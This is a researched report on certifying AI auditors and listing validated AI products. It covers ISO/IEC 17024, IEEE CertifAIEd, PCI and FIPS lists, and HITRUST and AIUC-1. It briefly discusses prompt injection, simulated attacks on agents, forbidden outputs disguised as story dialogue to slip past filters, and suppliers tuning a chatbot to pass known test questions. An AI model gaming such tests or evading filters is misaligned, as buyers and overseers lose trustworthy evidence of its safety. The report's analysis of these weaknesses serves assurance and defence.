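ISO published a new edition of the standard in March 2026. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, says the new edition strengthens the safeguards against conflicts of interest and recognises remote exams more clearly. He gives most attention to the new requirements on AI, perhaps partly because he runs a company that sells AI services to certifiers. Those requirements are in clause 6.5, according to the standard's foreword, which the Italian technical publisher Certifico reproduces.

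The standard's AI requirements concern AI that the certifier itself uses, for instance to write questions, score answers, watch remote candidates or handle appeals. The certifier has to check the AI's results and keep people in charge of the process. A certifier could meet these requirements in full while examining candidates on something unrelated to AI, so they do not make the standard a test of whether someone can audit AI.

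Certifiers have about three years to move to the new edition. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, will assess them against it from October 2027 and has set a final deadline of 31 March 2029, according to Melconian. IAS, another accreditation body, sets its deadline at 27 March 2029 in its *ISO/IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026). IAS will suspend any certifier that misses the date, and cancel the accreditation if the certifier cannot get the suspension lifted within six months.

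### Course certificates and accredited credentials

Anyone can run a course on AI auditing and give a certificate to everyone who finishes. The certificate shows that the holder attended and perhaps passed a test set by the instructors. The IEEE Standards Association, which runs IEEE's certification programmes, warns that its own assessor training certificate "does not imply authorized status" to assess or certify anything.

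Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 adds an outside check on the certifier. According to TRECCERT, an accredited certifier, the check covers whether the exam is secure, reliable and based on a valid job analysis, whether the process is impartial, and whether certified people have to recertify. Impartiality matters particularly when a certifier also sells courses, because failing too many students would reduce its course income.

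Accredited credentials for AI auditors are new, and the early ones cover ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ANAB accredited TRECCERT's Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor certifications for that standard. According to PECB (2026), UKAS accredited PECB's own Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor certifications on 18 August 2026. That accreditation was under the 2012 edition, so PECB still has to make the transition. Both companies advertise a world first, but TRECCERT claims to be the first with any national accreditation body and PECB only the first with UKAS. TRECCERT's standard price is €699 per certification, and candidates can take the exam online at any time.

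PECB describes the people it certifies as "implementing and auditing AI systems". The titles of both credentials are narrower and more accurate, because they refer to the management system standard, which does not cover the models themselves. UKAS examined PECB, not the people PECB certifies, so UKAS's name on a certificate is evidence about the exam more than about the person who passed it.

### How IEEE CertifAIEd works

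IEEE CertifAIEd applies all three parts of the certification model to AI products. It certifies individuals, authorises some of them to assess products and publishes registers of both. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Security and technical robustness are not separate criteria, so a product could do well on all four and still be easy to attack. IEEE has since worked with European organisations on a joint specification that grades AI systems on six principles, including technical robustness and safety.

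The first step is the professional certificate. IEEE asks applicants for at least one year's experience using AI at work, which need not include auditing or building it. Applicants take a course and pass an exam, and the certificate lasts three years. The self-study course and exam together cost $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for others. A retake costs $299. IEEE recommends the certificate to human resources staff, insurance underwriters, lawmakers and system developers, among others. Many holders probably do not plan to assess AI systems, and the certificate should not be taken as evidence that they are able to.

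Someone who wants to assess products then takes a practical master class, which IEEE says gives the experience needed to conduct an assessment. Those who complete it become lead assessors. A new lead assessor pays $999 a year for a licence to carry out assessments and use the "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. IEEE grants this licence to an individual, and its published steps include no separate check on the assessor's employer. In the payment card scheme, the employer has to qualify too, so the council can still hold the firm responsible for quality control after the assessor leaves.

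A licensed assessor can submit a finished assessment to IEEE's register on the client's behalf. IEEE calls this a basic review and says it does not meet the requirements for full certification. The two results are easy to confuse because both carry the CertifAIEd name.

| | Listed assessment | Full certification |
|---|---|---|
| What it claims | An individual assessor reviewed the product with the programme's tools | The product met the ethical criteria that applied to it |
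| Who decides | A licensed lead assessor | A certifier authorised by IEEE, after an assessor's work |
| What the company may show | The "Assessed with" logo | The CertifAIEd mark |
| IEEE's published fee | $499 a year per assessment | $2,999 once, to upgrade a listed assessment, less the listing fee |

Companies can also apply for full certification directly, at a cost that depends on the size and scope of the work. The City of Vienna did so and became the first city to earn the mark.

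### From risk profile to certificate

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes the full process. The assessor and the company first agree on what to examine and how the product works. They then draw up a risk profile of which human values the product affects and how strongly. This profile determines which criteria apply. The company collects evidence for each criterion, while the assessor explains the criteria and comments on the evidence. In a document called a Case for Ethics, the company then argues that the product conforms. Finally, a separate certifier reviews the case and related material, writes a report and decides whether to issue the certificate.

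As in ISO/IEC 42001 audits, someone other than the assessor makes the final decision, but here that person starts from a case written by the company. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and tests it for bias only on applicants for office jobs, although its customers also use it to hire drivers. If the Case for Ethics says only that the software was tested on "applicants", the certifier will see nothing obviously missing. The assessor is best placed to ask where the applicants came from, so much of the certificate's value depends on whether that one person thought to ask.

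The choice of assessor could also change the result through the risk profile. One assessor might persuade the company that its software strongly affects privacy, while another accepts that the effect is small. They would then apply different criteria to the same product. Even a careful certifier might not notice, since each case would address the criteria selected for it.

### Counting the assessors and the products

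IEEE's public register of certified professionals had 242 entries on 25 November 2026. Two people appear to be on it twice, so it named about 240 individuals. Only 19 entries showed master skills, lead assessor status or an assessment licence. If the register is up to date, at most 19 of those people could carry out an assessment for listing.

Two years earlier, the IEEE Standards Association had announced that 167 people in 28 countries were authorised assessors. The register's total is more than 40% higher, but the two figures are not comparable, because the earlier one covered people authorised to assess and the register includes everyone with a professional certificate. IEEE has also reorganised its credentials in the meantime, so the small number of marked entries does not prove that assessors have left.

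The same announcement did not say how many products had been certified. That number would measure demand from companies and their customers better than the number of certified individuals, because an individual may buy a credential simply to improve a CV. A short list of products would mean that relying parties had little experience of the mark and that few certificates had been tested by later events. It would not show that the assessments were poor. It would not show that they were strict either, because the register omits products that failed or whose developers gave up halfway. To tell strictness from lack of interest, a buyer would need to know how many companies applied and how many IEEE refused.

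### Does passing an exam make someone a good auditor?

An exam can measure some of what an auditor needs. It can test whether a candidate knows what a criterion requires, can calculate a difference in error rates between two groups, and can recognise a conflict of interest in a written example. Auditors who cannot do these things will probably do bad work, so a credential that excludes them is useful.

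Judgement is much harder to examine. Suppose a bank's AI model approves fewer loans for one ethnic group, and the bank attributes the difference to income. The auditor has to decide whether that explanation is good enough. Experienced auditors may disagree, and examiners usually avoid questions on which experts disagree because they cannot mark the answers fairly. Exams therefore tend to concentrate on the settled parts of a job. A lot of the important work in AI auditing is unsettled, so a fair exam can still leave out much of what separates a good auditor from a mediocre one.

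Scepticism is also difficult to test because exam candidates know that somebody has probably hidden a fault in the case. An auditor on the fourth day with a friendly client, whose records have all been in order so far, gets no such warning. The exam may show that a candidate can find a contradiction when looking for one, but an audit also requires them to keep looking when nothing seems wrong.

Practical testing is easier to examine, but examining it takes equipment, time and an observer. IEEE's master class gives candidates some practice, which makes the lead assessor credential better evidence of practical skill than the professional certificate. Practice with the wrong method can still do harm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.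 If a scheme trained all its assessors to use one of those tools, they would repeat the same mistake in every assessment.

The roadmap also reports research with Britain's Alan Turing Institute on the skills AI auditors need. Auditors of governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. All of them need to understand risks, regulation and the wider effects of AI on society. Firms told the researchers that they mostly train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. This is a reason for buyers to be cautious about treating a course and an exam as sufficient preparation.

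PECB, TRECCERT and IEEE promote their credentials without publishing figures on how well the holders go on to audit. Even if certified people produced better audits than uncertified people, the credential might not be the reason, because firms that pay for credentials may also hire more carefully and allow more time for each audit. Studying only those who passed could instead make the exam look useless, even if it had correctly kept out many weak candidates, because passing scores lie close together.

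A certifier could learn more by inviting everyone who sat the exam, including those who failed, to work through the same set of audit files a year later. The certifier would plant faults in the files without telling the candidates how many. If those who passed found many more faults than those who failed, buyers would have a good reason to trust the exam. If the two groups did about equally well, buyers could infer little about audit quality from the credential, however well the certifier ran it. Without such results for a particular credential, buyers can reasonably use it to rule out unprepared candidates, but not to choose between two people who both hold it.

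### Why the United Kingdom started with people

In a roadmap published on 3 September 2025, the British government considered which of three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance it should pursue first. AI assurance is the work of checking and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government could support credentials for individuals, certify the processes that assurance firms use (a method for bias audits, for example), or rely on accreditation of the firms themselves. The roadmap did not cover the certification of AI products.

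The government chose individuals for the near term, mainly because it considered the market too immature for the alternatives. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. The roadmap cited the example of security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, which took six months to a year on average. AI assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method is hard to change when better ones appear. According to the roadmap, certifying processes now could also suggest a consensus that does not exist. The roadmap cited two obstacles to accreditation: there were too few suitable standards, and the firms' services varied too much to write general requirements for all of them.

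The lack of consensus also makes it harder to examine individuals. But a competent person can adopt a better method next year without asking anyone to recertify it, which is a good reason to start with people in a field that changes this fast. The government was cautious about its own choice. It thought an immediate professional standard and regulated industry body might be premature, and planned to agree on ethics and skills before creating a credential.

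The roadmap defines credentials less carefully. It describes professional certification as a chance to develop knowledge, with accredited trainers protecting quality, and uses "registration" for an assessment of existing skills against professional standards. Under ISO/IEC 17024, the purpose of certification is to assess competence, whoever did the training. If the eventual British scheme accredited the trainers but not the exam, its credential would be closer to a course certificate than to certification under that standard.

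Accountants raised the different question of how auditors should work once qualified. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of technology policy, noted that existing standards such as ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, can already apply to AI, but that people still debate whether they are sufficient. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also notes that professionalisation can include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices as well as certification.

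In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do the preparatory work. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium's first-year tasks include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and an account of the information that auditors need from developers. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) explains that AI auditing is the likely starting point for a later certification scheme because it is the most mature part of the market.

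The consortium has not decided whether the profession should use certification or registration. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says a professional register is a likely way for people to show they follow the code of ethics. Such a register could be useful, particularly if the consortium removes people who break the code. But like California's, it would not by itself show that anyone on it can test a model.

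According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the sector still had no agreed skills framework by September 2026, and the consortium was continuing its work on the profession at the start of December. The consortium has an initial term of one year, and its tasks for that year do not include writing an exam. For now, a British buyer who wants an individual AI auditor with an accredited credential therefore has to rely on management-system credentials.

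## What a list of validated AI products can vouch for

Most buyers never hire an auditor, so a credential that helps them choose one is of little use. They would rather look up a product on a list, see that somebody competent has examined it, and buy it. For such a list to work in AI, the scheme owner has to check products properly before listing them, and the product a buyer installs has to match the one the assessor examined. The second condition is much harder to meet for AI than for most products.

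Two older lists, the payment card council's list of payment software and the US government's list of cryptographic modules, show how schemes deal with both conditions. Cryptographic modules are hardware or software that encrypts data, and they get on the list by meeting a federal standard called FIPS 140. Federal security controls require encryption to come from a validated module, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, so a vendor without a certificate can lose government customers.

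### From submission to listing

Take a company that sells software for shop tills and wants version 4.1 on the payment software list. An assessor firm writes a Report on Validation against the Secure Software Standard. If the council accepts the report, it adds an entry to its public list, PCI Security Standards Council's *Validated Payment Software*, with these fields:

- the company and the software
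- the version of the standard that the assessor used
- the current status
- the assessor firm
- the next revalidation date and the expiry date

Two products on the list may have met different requirements if they were validated against different versions of the standard, and the version is easy to overlook. The list does not record how the assessor tested the software or what problems came up.

The council reviews the reports for quality, but it does not independently confirm their contents or test the software. A shop that trusts the entry is therefore trusting one firm's work. The entry names that firm, so if the shop later hears that the firm did poor work, it can find out which other products the firm assessed.

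For a cryptographic module, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends its report to a validation programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) divides the review into stages, including a wait in the queue and coordination. NIST also publishes a list of modules in process. These modules have not yet been validated, though a hurried buyer could easily think they had been.

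Slides by Corsec (2017), a consultancy for vendors, show that a certificate has a number, the laboratory's accreditation code and an expiry date. It also comes with a public security policy, which describes the module and how to run it in the mode the laboratory tested. Buyers can use this policy to compare a product with the one tested. A list of validated AI products would need a similar document.

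### When the vendor changes the product

Software vendors often release new versions, so every list of validated products needs a rule for updates. The PCI Security Standards Council says its earlier list of payment applications required a new assessment for a major update and a change analysis for a minor one. Vendors had to hire an outside assessor even for a minor update. The assessor firm Schellman reports that under the newer framework, vendors need an outside assessor only for a major change.

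The council's programme guide includes a template for describing the impact of a change and a method for numbering versions. A vendor can use wildcards in a version number, so that one entry covers, for example, every version from 4.1.0 to 4.1.9. Integrity360, a security company, advises vendors to use wildcards and to qualify under the council's software development standard, which makes the smallest changes easier to handle. The council then relies partly on the vendor's development process instead of a new review of the product.

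NIST's rules distinguished more kinds of change. The rules below applied to modules under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard. They come from Corsec's slides and from *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) by atsec, a testing laboratory.

| Change to the module | Work required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the expiry date is approaching | No retesting, if the module still meets all requirements | New certificate with a later expiry date |
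| Fix for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue | Tests to check that the fix broke nothing else | Updated certificate with the same expiry date |
| Up to 30% of security-relevant features | Laboratory tests and a new report | New certificate for five years |
| More than 30% of security-relevant features | The equivalent of a new validation | New certificate |

The second row addresses a problem that any AI list will also have. If a vendor lost its certificate with every change, a vendor that found a security hole would have to either leave the hole open or sell an uncertified product. NIST therefore waived its fee for security fixes and reviewed them quickly.

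NIST also lets vendors put several similar hardware modules on one certificate. Its *FIPS 140-3 Resources* specifies which tests to repeat based on how the modules differ, for example in their memory or their input and output ports. This is a sensible way to design a partial retest because it ties each kind of difference to the tests it could affect.

### Expired, historical and withdrawn entries

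Validation of payment software lasts three years unless it expires early, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *When must validated payment software be revalidated?* (2021). The vendor must revalidate every year in between. Integrity360 reports that, under the 2026 revision of the standard, a product has a 45-day grace period before the council marks it as expired, after which it needs a completely new assessment to be validated again. Customers who deployed the software before it expired may generally keep using it.

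NIST moves old certificates to a historical list. A FIPS 140-2 certificate stayed active for five years or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first, according to atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2022). Federal agencies should not include historical modules in new purchases, but they can keep modules already in their systems. Potter first treated the move to the historical list as a loss of validation in *The CMVP Historical Validation List Is Here with a Vengeance* (2017). A week later, after talking to the CMVP, he added a correction saying that NIST had not revoked the certificates and that it recommended agencies assess the risk of keeping the modules.

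If even a specialist in FIPS validation can misread the status, ordinary buyers will too. An entry may stop being active because it expired, because the scheme moved to a newer standard, or because someone found a dangerous flaw. A hospital might reasonably keep using a product for a few months in the first two cases, but in the third it may need to switch the product off the same day. A list of AI products should therefore give the reason beside the status.

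The payment card council has a separate procedure for dangerous flaws. The vendor must first warn the council by email, then send a written notice that includes a severity score. The council can then withdraw its acceptance. The procedure depends on the vendor reporting a problem that may drive customers away, so an AI scheme should also take reports from users and outside researchers.

### Fifteen invented products on the ENERGY STAR list

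Both schemes require an outside body to examine the product. In *Energy Star Program* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, showed what can happen without that step. ENERGY STAR is a federal label for energy-efficient products that comes with a public list. GAO investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 invented products.

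The programme accepted 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because an automated system had found the energy figures plausible. The fake company's website illustrated its air cleaner with a picture of a space heater that had a feather duster and fly strips attached.

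The main weakness was that the programme accepted most manufacturers' figures without checking them. Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials followed up on the verification for a light bulb and a fan, and rejected both. They emailed the fake company to ask whether its air cleaner met a safety standard, and accepted its word. They had not ruled on the fourth product, a string of decorative lights. Of the 16 products that needed no outside check, the programme accepted 14 and had not decided on the other two.

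GAO's experiment shows that the entry process was unlikely to stop a dishonest manufacturer. Real companies also tried to buy from two of the fake firms after finding them listed as partners, so buyers were relying on the list more than its checks justified. The figures do not show how many of the 40,000 real products on the list were bad, because GAO chose its products to probe the controls. GAO also did not test the programme's efforts to catch bad products after listing them.

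The Environmental Protection Agency had already planned this reform when GAO published. Under its December 2009 plan, which GAO supported, approved laboratories and trade organisations would test products in most categories before certification. The air cleaner case also suggests that a rule requiring outside verification achieves nothing if officials accept the applicant's word that it took place. For the decorative lights, GAO submitted results from an invented laboratory. An AI scheme should therefore get each report directly from the assessor, as NIST does from its laboratories.

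### What counts as the product

Till software is a set of files with a version number, but the boundaries of an AI product are much less clear. A hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, for example, contains a language model, whose weights are the numbers that the developer set by training it. It also has a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and filters that block certain questions or answers. It retrieves passages from a store of leaflets and uses a tool to look up prescriptions. Its settings control things such as how much the answers vary. The hospital may offer it to anyone on the internet or only to nurses who have logged in.

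A change to any of these can give a patient a different answer, even if the weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift. It also mentions parts that a buyer may never see, such as rules that send some requests to a different model, or the thresholds that trigger the supplier's monitoring alarms.

Suppliers also run several variants of a model at once. Brundage and colleagues mention previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They warn that auditors could find the main product well controlled but miss a riskier variant. A list entry that gives only a model's brand name would make this mistake more likely.

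An entry therefore has to identify each part. For weights that the buyer can download, it could include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. But many suppliers keep the weights on their computers and let customers reach the model over the internet. Those customers can't check a fingerprint and have to trust that the version name still refers to the same weights. The scheme could require such a supplier to keep each listed version fixed and to let an assessor check the fingerprint on the supplier's computers.

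ISO/IEC's 2024 draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* has each scheme choose its "object of conformity", the thing its requirements apply to. It lists 25 properties that a scheme might assess, from accuracy to verifiability. Some early commenters objected that assessing all of them would take too long, and the drafters replied that a scheme would probably start with a few.

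The drafters also proposed a useful test for deciding which properties to keep. A property must be stated as a specific requirement before anyone can assess a product against it. "Trustworthiness" would probably fail this test, while "answers at least 95% of these 2,000 questions correctly" would pass. The draft spends less than one of its 38 pages on vulnerabilities, patches and updates, although these may be the hardest part of an AI list.

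### Which changes undo a claim

Suppose an assessor asked the hospital's chatbot a fixed set of 2,000 questions and found unsafe advice in fewer than 1% of the answers. The table sorts changes the hospital might make afterward by how they would affect that claim.

| Change | Effect on the claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the chat page | It stands | The chatbot receives and produces the same text |
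| Fifty new leaflets | Partial retest | Only questions that draw on the new leaflets should get different answers |
| A less strict output filter | Partial retest | The assessor can run the new filter on the answers already collected |
| A reworded system prompt | Repeat of all 2,000 questions | The new wording could affect any answer |
| A new tool that orders medicines | The claim no longer covers the product's main risk | The assessor tested advice, and the chatbot can now act |
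| New weights | Void | The assessor never tested this model |

A change to a product can void one claim about it and leave another intact. New model weights would invalidate the result on unsafe advice, but not a finding that the website encrypts its traffic with a validated module. The list should therefore give each claim its own status rather than one status for the whole product. Otherwise the scheme would have to withdraw sound findings along with doubtful ones, or keep doubtful findings to avoid losing the sound ones.

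NIST's 30% threshold would not work well for AI products. Engineers can usually trace which security features of a module a change has touched. But retraining can slightly alter every weight in a model and barely change its answers, and one new sentence in the system prompt may change hundreds of answers without altering any weights. Counting the answers that differ on a repeated test would be more informative. The assessor would have to keep some questions secret, since a supplier who knew them all could tune the chatbot to pass.

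Somebody also has to decide which row of the table a change belongs in. The supplier knows the change best, but it saves money by calling it minor. Contributors to ISO/IEC's draft disagreed on a related question, whether to combine a certificate for the AI system with one for the developer's management system. Opponents objected that an organisation under a management system standard sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, either of which may fall short of what buyers expect. Both sides have a point. A well-run supplier deserves more freedom to classify small changes, much like the freedom that payment software vendors with a qualified development process already have. The assessor could then retest a random sample of the changes the supplier called minor.

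### Certificates that lapse when their assumptions fail

Brundage and colleagues argue that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often. They would have each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. The certificate would also define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

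A monitoring program could compare the live configuration of the hospital's chatbot with the certified one every hour. If the supplier replaced the model, the chatbot's entry would change from "active" to "under review" within a day. On a list with yearly revalidation, the entry could remain active for months if the supplier did not report the change.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release or a serious incident when they happen, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automatic monitoring. Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation and information security already tie approvals to conditions the holder must keep meeting.

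There is no agreed standard for how large a change should trigger recertification of an AI system. A monitoring program easily detects a new model version. It is less likely to detect that patients have started asking about a new drug that the test did not cover, although this could make the test result just as outdated.

Cost is another objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit of one advanced AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. A supplier that released new weights six times a year and paid for an audit each time would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. Only large companies could afford this, and smaller ones might delay useful improvements. Frequent lapses would also cause problems for hospitals, which can't replace a chatbot every time its entry changes.

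This supports short grace periods for changes that pose no obvious danger, and mostly automatic partial retests. It also supports narrow claims, because fewer changes can invalidate them and they cost less to retest. It does not justify leaving an entry active once the scheme owner knows that its basis no longer holds.

### HITRUST and AIUC-1

Two certifications for AI systems already deal with some of these problems. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, offers one for the security of providers' deployed AI systems. Companies that only use another provider's AI cannot get it. The assessment covers the model, the platform, any specialised computing equipment and the surrounding IT. It examines these parts in use, so it avoids certifying a model that behaves differently once someone builds a product around it.

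The assessment has up to 44 requirements specific to AI security and covers 13 threats, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the broader HITRUST assessment it is attached to. Over two years, many of the parts of the AI system that the assessor examined may change. A chatbot that advises on medicines could also meet the security requirements and still recommend the wrong dose, and HITRUST says the certificate does not settle other concerns such as privacy, ethics and transparency.

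AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited for the scheme, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?*. The company seeking the certificate first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's safeguards and help fix them. After that, AIUC tests the agents with simulated attacks, and an auditor reviews the evidence.

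An AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific system or product and lasts 12 months. It stays valid only if technical tests are repeated at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent. Testing this often suits AI better than testing once a year, but a supplier could still replace the model the day after a test and sell the new version for almost three months before the next one.

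On 30 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that runs a public registry of cloud and AI providers called STAR, announced that providers already listed there could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries if they had the certification. The mark appears on the organisation's entry, and the announcement mentions no field for the agent's name or model version. A provider with one certified agent and five uncertified ones could therefore have the mark, and a buyer of one of the other five might wrongly think it was certified.

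In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes a similar gap in the certification itself. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit, including which tools and data flows are in scope. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results. A public list should include this information so that each buyer doesn't have to ask for it.

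Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on its insurance if it certified unsafe agents. That is a real incentive, but it is strongest for harms that lead to claims and weaker for harms that the policy excludes. Even with that incentive, it is awkward for AIUC to help a client fix its safeguards and then test them. ISO's rules forbid certifiers of management systems from combining these two roles.

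### When listed parts fail together

A buyer may want to assemble an AI system from listed parts, as a shop might combine a validated card reader with validated software. Suppose a listed model gave a forbidden output on 1% of test prompts, and a listed filter missed 2% of forbidden outputs. The buyer would expect the model to produce 100 forbidden outputs in 10,000 prompts and the filter to miss two of them, a rate of one failure per 5,000 prompts.

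That calculation assumes that the filter catches as large a share of this model's forbidden outputs as it did of those in its own test. If it misses half of them, 50 out of 10,000 prompts end in failure. The system then fails 25 times as often as the buyer expected, although both entries are accurate.

Such a large difference could easily arise. For example, the filter's assessor might have used 1,000 forbidden outputs, 960 plainly worded and 40 disguised, for instance as dialogue in a story. If the filter caught all the plain ones and half of the disguised ones, it missed 20, or 2%. But if the developer has already trained the model to refuse plain requests, and all the forbidden outputs it still produces are disguised, the filter would miss about half of them.

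An attacker who finds a disguise that gets past both the model and the filter will use it repeatedly, so their attempts may succeed most of the time, whatever the average success rate on the test prompts.

The buyer can detect a bad combination with a modest test of the assembled system. If the true failure rate is one in 200, 1,000 prompts would produce about five failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. If the rate is one in 5,000, the same test would most likely produce no failures. Confirming a rate that low takes a much larger test, since the buyer would need about 15,000 independent prompts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 5,000.

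Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole by one of its parts. They warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm as part of an agent that works for hours and uses many tools. Conversely, strong controls may make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use, in which case a poor list entry for the model alone would put buyers off a good product.

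They conclude that auditors of leading AI developers should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. This makes sense for a government worried about what such a company might do, including with unreleased models. A hospital that buys one chatbot mostly needs to know how that chatbot behaves in the hospital. The hospital also has some interest in the company, since an intruder who could tamper with the model's weights could undermine every other safeguard. But a favourable report on the company would not replace a test of the chatbot.

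### Claims narrow enough to list

Some claims about components are specific enough to put on a list. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes standards with methods for testing particular properties. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of classification systems, and IEEE 3129 covers the robustness of image recognition services. An entry based on one of these could give the result, the dataset and the exact version tested. An entry for a filter could give its miss rate and false alarm rate at a stated setting, with separate figures for plain and disguised text. Those separate figures would have warned the buyer in the example above.

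Claims about hard limits are better still, because they depend less on the rest of the system. Suppose an agent's payment tool refuses any payment above $100 unless a person approves it. An assessor can check the tool as ordinary software, and the limit holds whichever model the agent uses. But the claim covers only individual payments, so the agent could still make ten payments of $100 without approval. A buyer who wants to limit total spending would need a tool that also has a daily limit.

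Narrow entries save a lot of repeated work, even though buyers still have to test the assembled system. If 200 hospitals each paid $30,000 to test the same model for the same property, they would spend $6 million. A single listed test at that price, followed by a $5,000 check at each hospital, would cost $1.03 million. The hospitals could spend part of the savings on testing what only they can test, such as how the chatbot handles their own leaflets.

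Despite these savings, listing a model is dangerous if hospitals skip the second step because the model is "on the list". The fake ENERGY STAR manufacturers received orders simply because they were listed, and an AI supplier will naturally advertise its listing more prominently than its limits. The scheme owner can reduce this risk by listing components separately from complete systems, as the payment card council does for point-to-point encryption. It could also require every advertisement that mentions a component's listing to say that the buyer must test the component with the rest of the system.

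## How disagreement between assessors is measured and what it does to a certificate

Different assessors may have scored two chatbots on the same list. If one chatbot scored 78 for safety and the other 71, a hospital can't tell from the scores alone whether the first is safer or its assessor marks more generously. To find out, several assessors have to examine the same systems so that their results can be compared.

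### Three reasons for a different result

One assessor may be stricter than another and give every system about five points less (level noise). Two equally strict assessors may still rank systems differently, perhaps because one worries more about privacy and the other about wrong answers (pattern noise). A single assessor may also give the same system 72 on Monday and 66 on Friday (occasion noise). Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use these terms in their book *Noise*, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

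A scheme owner would deal with each of these differently. If it knew how strict an assessor was, it could adjust that assessor's scores. If assessors rank systems differently, the requirements may be vague. If an assessor's scores vary from day to day, the procedure needs to be more fixed. But when two assessors differ by eight points on one system, nobody can tell which of the three is responsible. The scheme owner needs scores on many systems to recognise strictness, and repeated scores from the same assessor to recognise day-to-day variation.

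### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the standard ISO 5725, distinguishes two sets of conditions for measuring how much laboratory results vary. Under repeatability conditions, the same operator tests identical items with the same method and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and the items stay the same, but the laboratory, the operator and the equipment change. Results normally vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

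An assessor firm can show that its test is repeatable by running it twice and getting the same answer. But a buyer comparing products assessed by different firms needs to know whether the test is reproducible, meaning that other firms would also get the same answer, and one firm cannot show that alone.

ISO 5725 applies only to methods that produce a single number on a continuous scale. It could therefore cover the rate at which a filter misses forbidden outputs, but not a pass-or-fail verdict. It also assumes that everyone measures identical items, so two firms testing a chatbot would need the same model version, system prompt and settings.

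### How much of a score reflects the system

Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for dividing the variation in scores among its sources. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* (Ankomah, Annan-Brew and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how supervisors in Ghana rate student teachers. The methods measure variation as variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

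If several assessors each score the same systems once, the variance has three parts: real differences between systems, differences in strictness, and remaining error. The remaining error combines different rankings with variation between occasions. Dependability is the share of the variance that comes from the systems. When each system's score is the mean of *n* randomly drawn assessors, the formula is:

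dependability = system variance / (system variance + (strictness variance + remaining error) / *n*)

In an invented scheme, the variance in scores is 100 between systems, 25 from assessors' strictness and 75 from remaining error. The dependability of one assessor is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.50, so half of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the systems. The mean of three assessors has a dependability of 100 / (100 + 33.3), or 0.75. Staff performance ratings may be even less dependable than the single assessor in this example. Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote *Noise*, told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of such a rating is related to actual performance.

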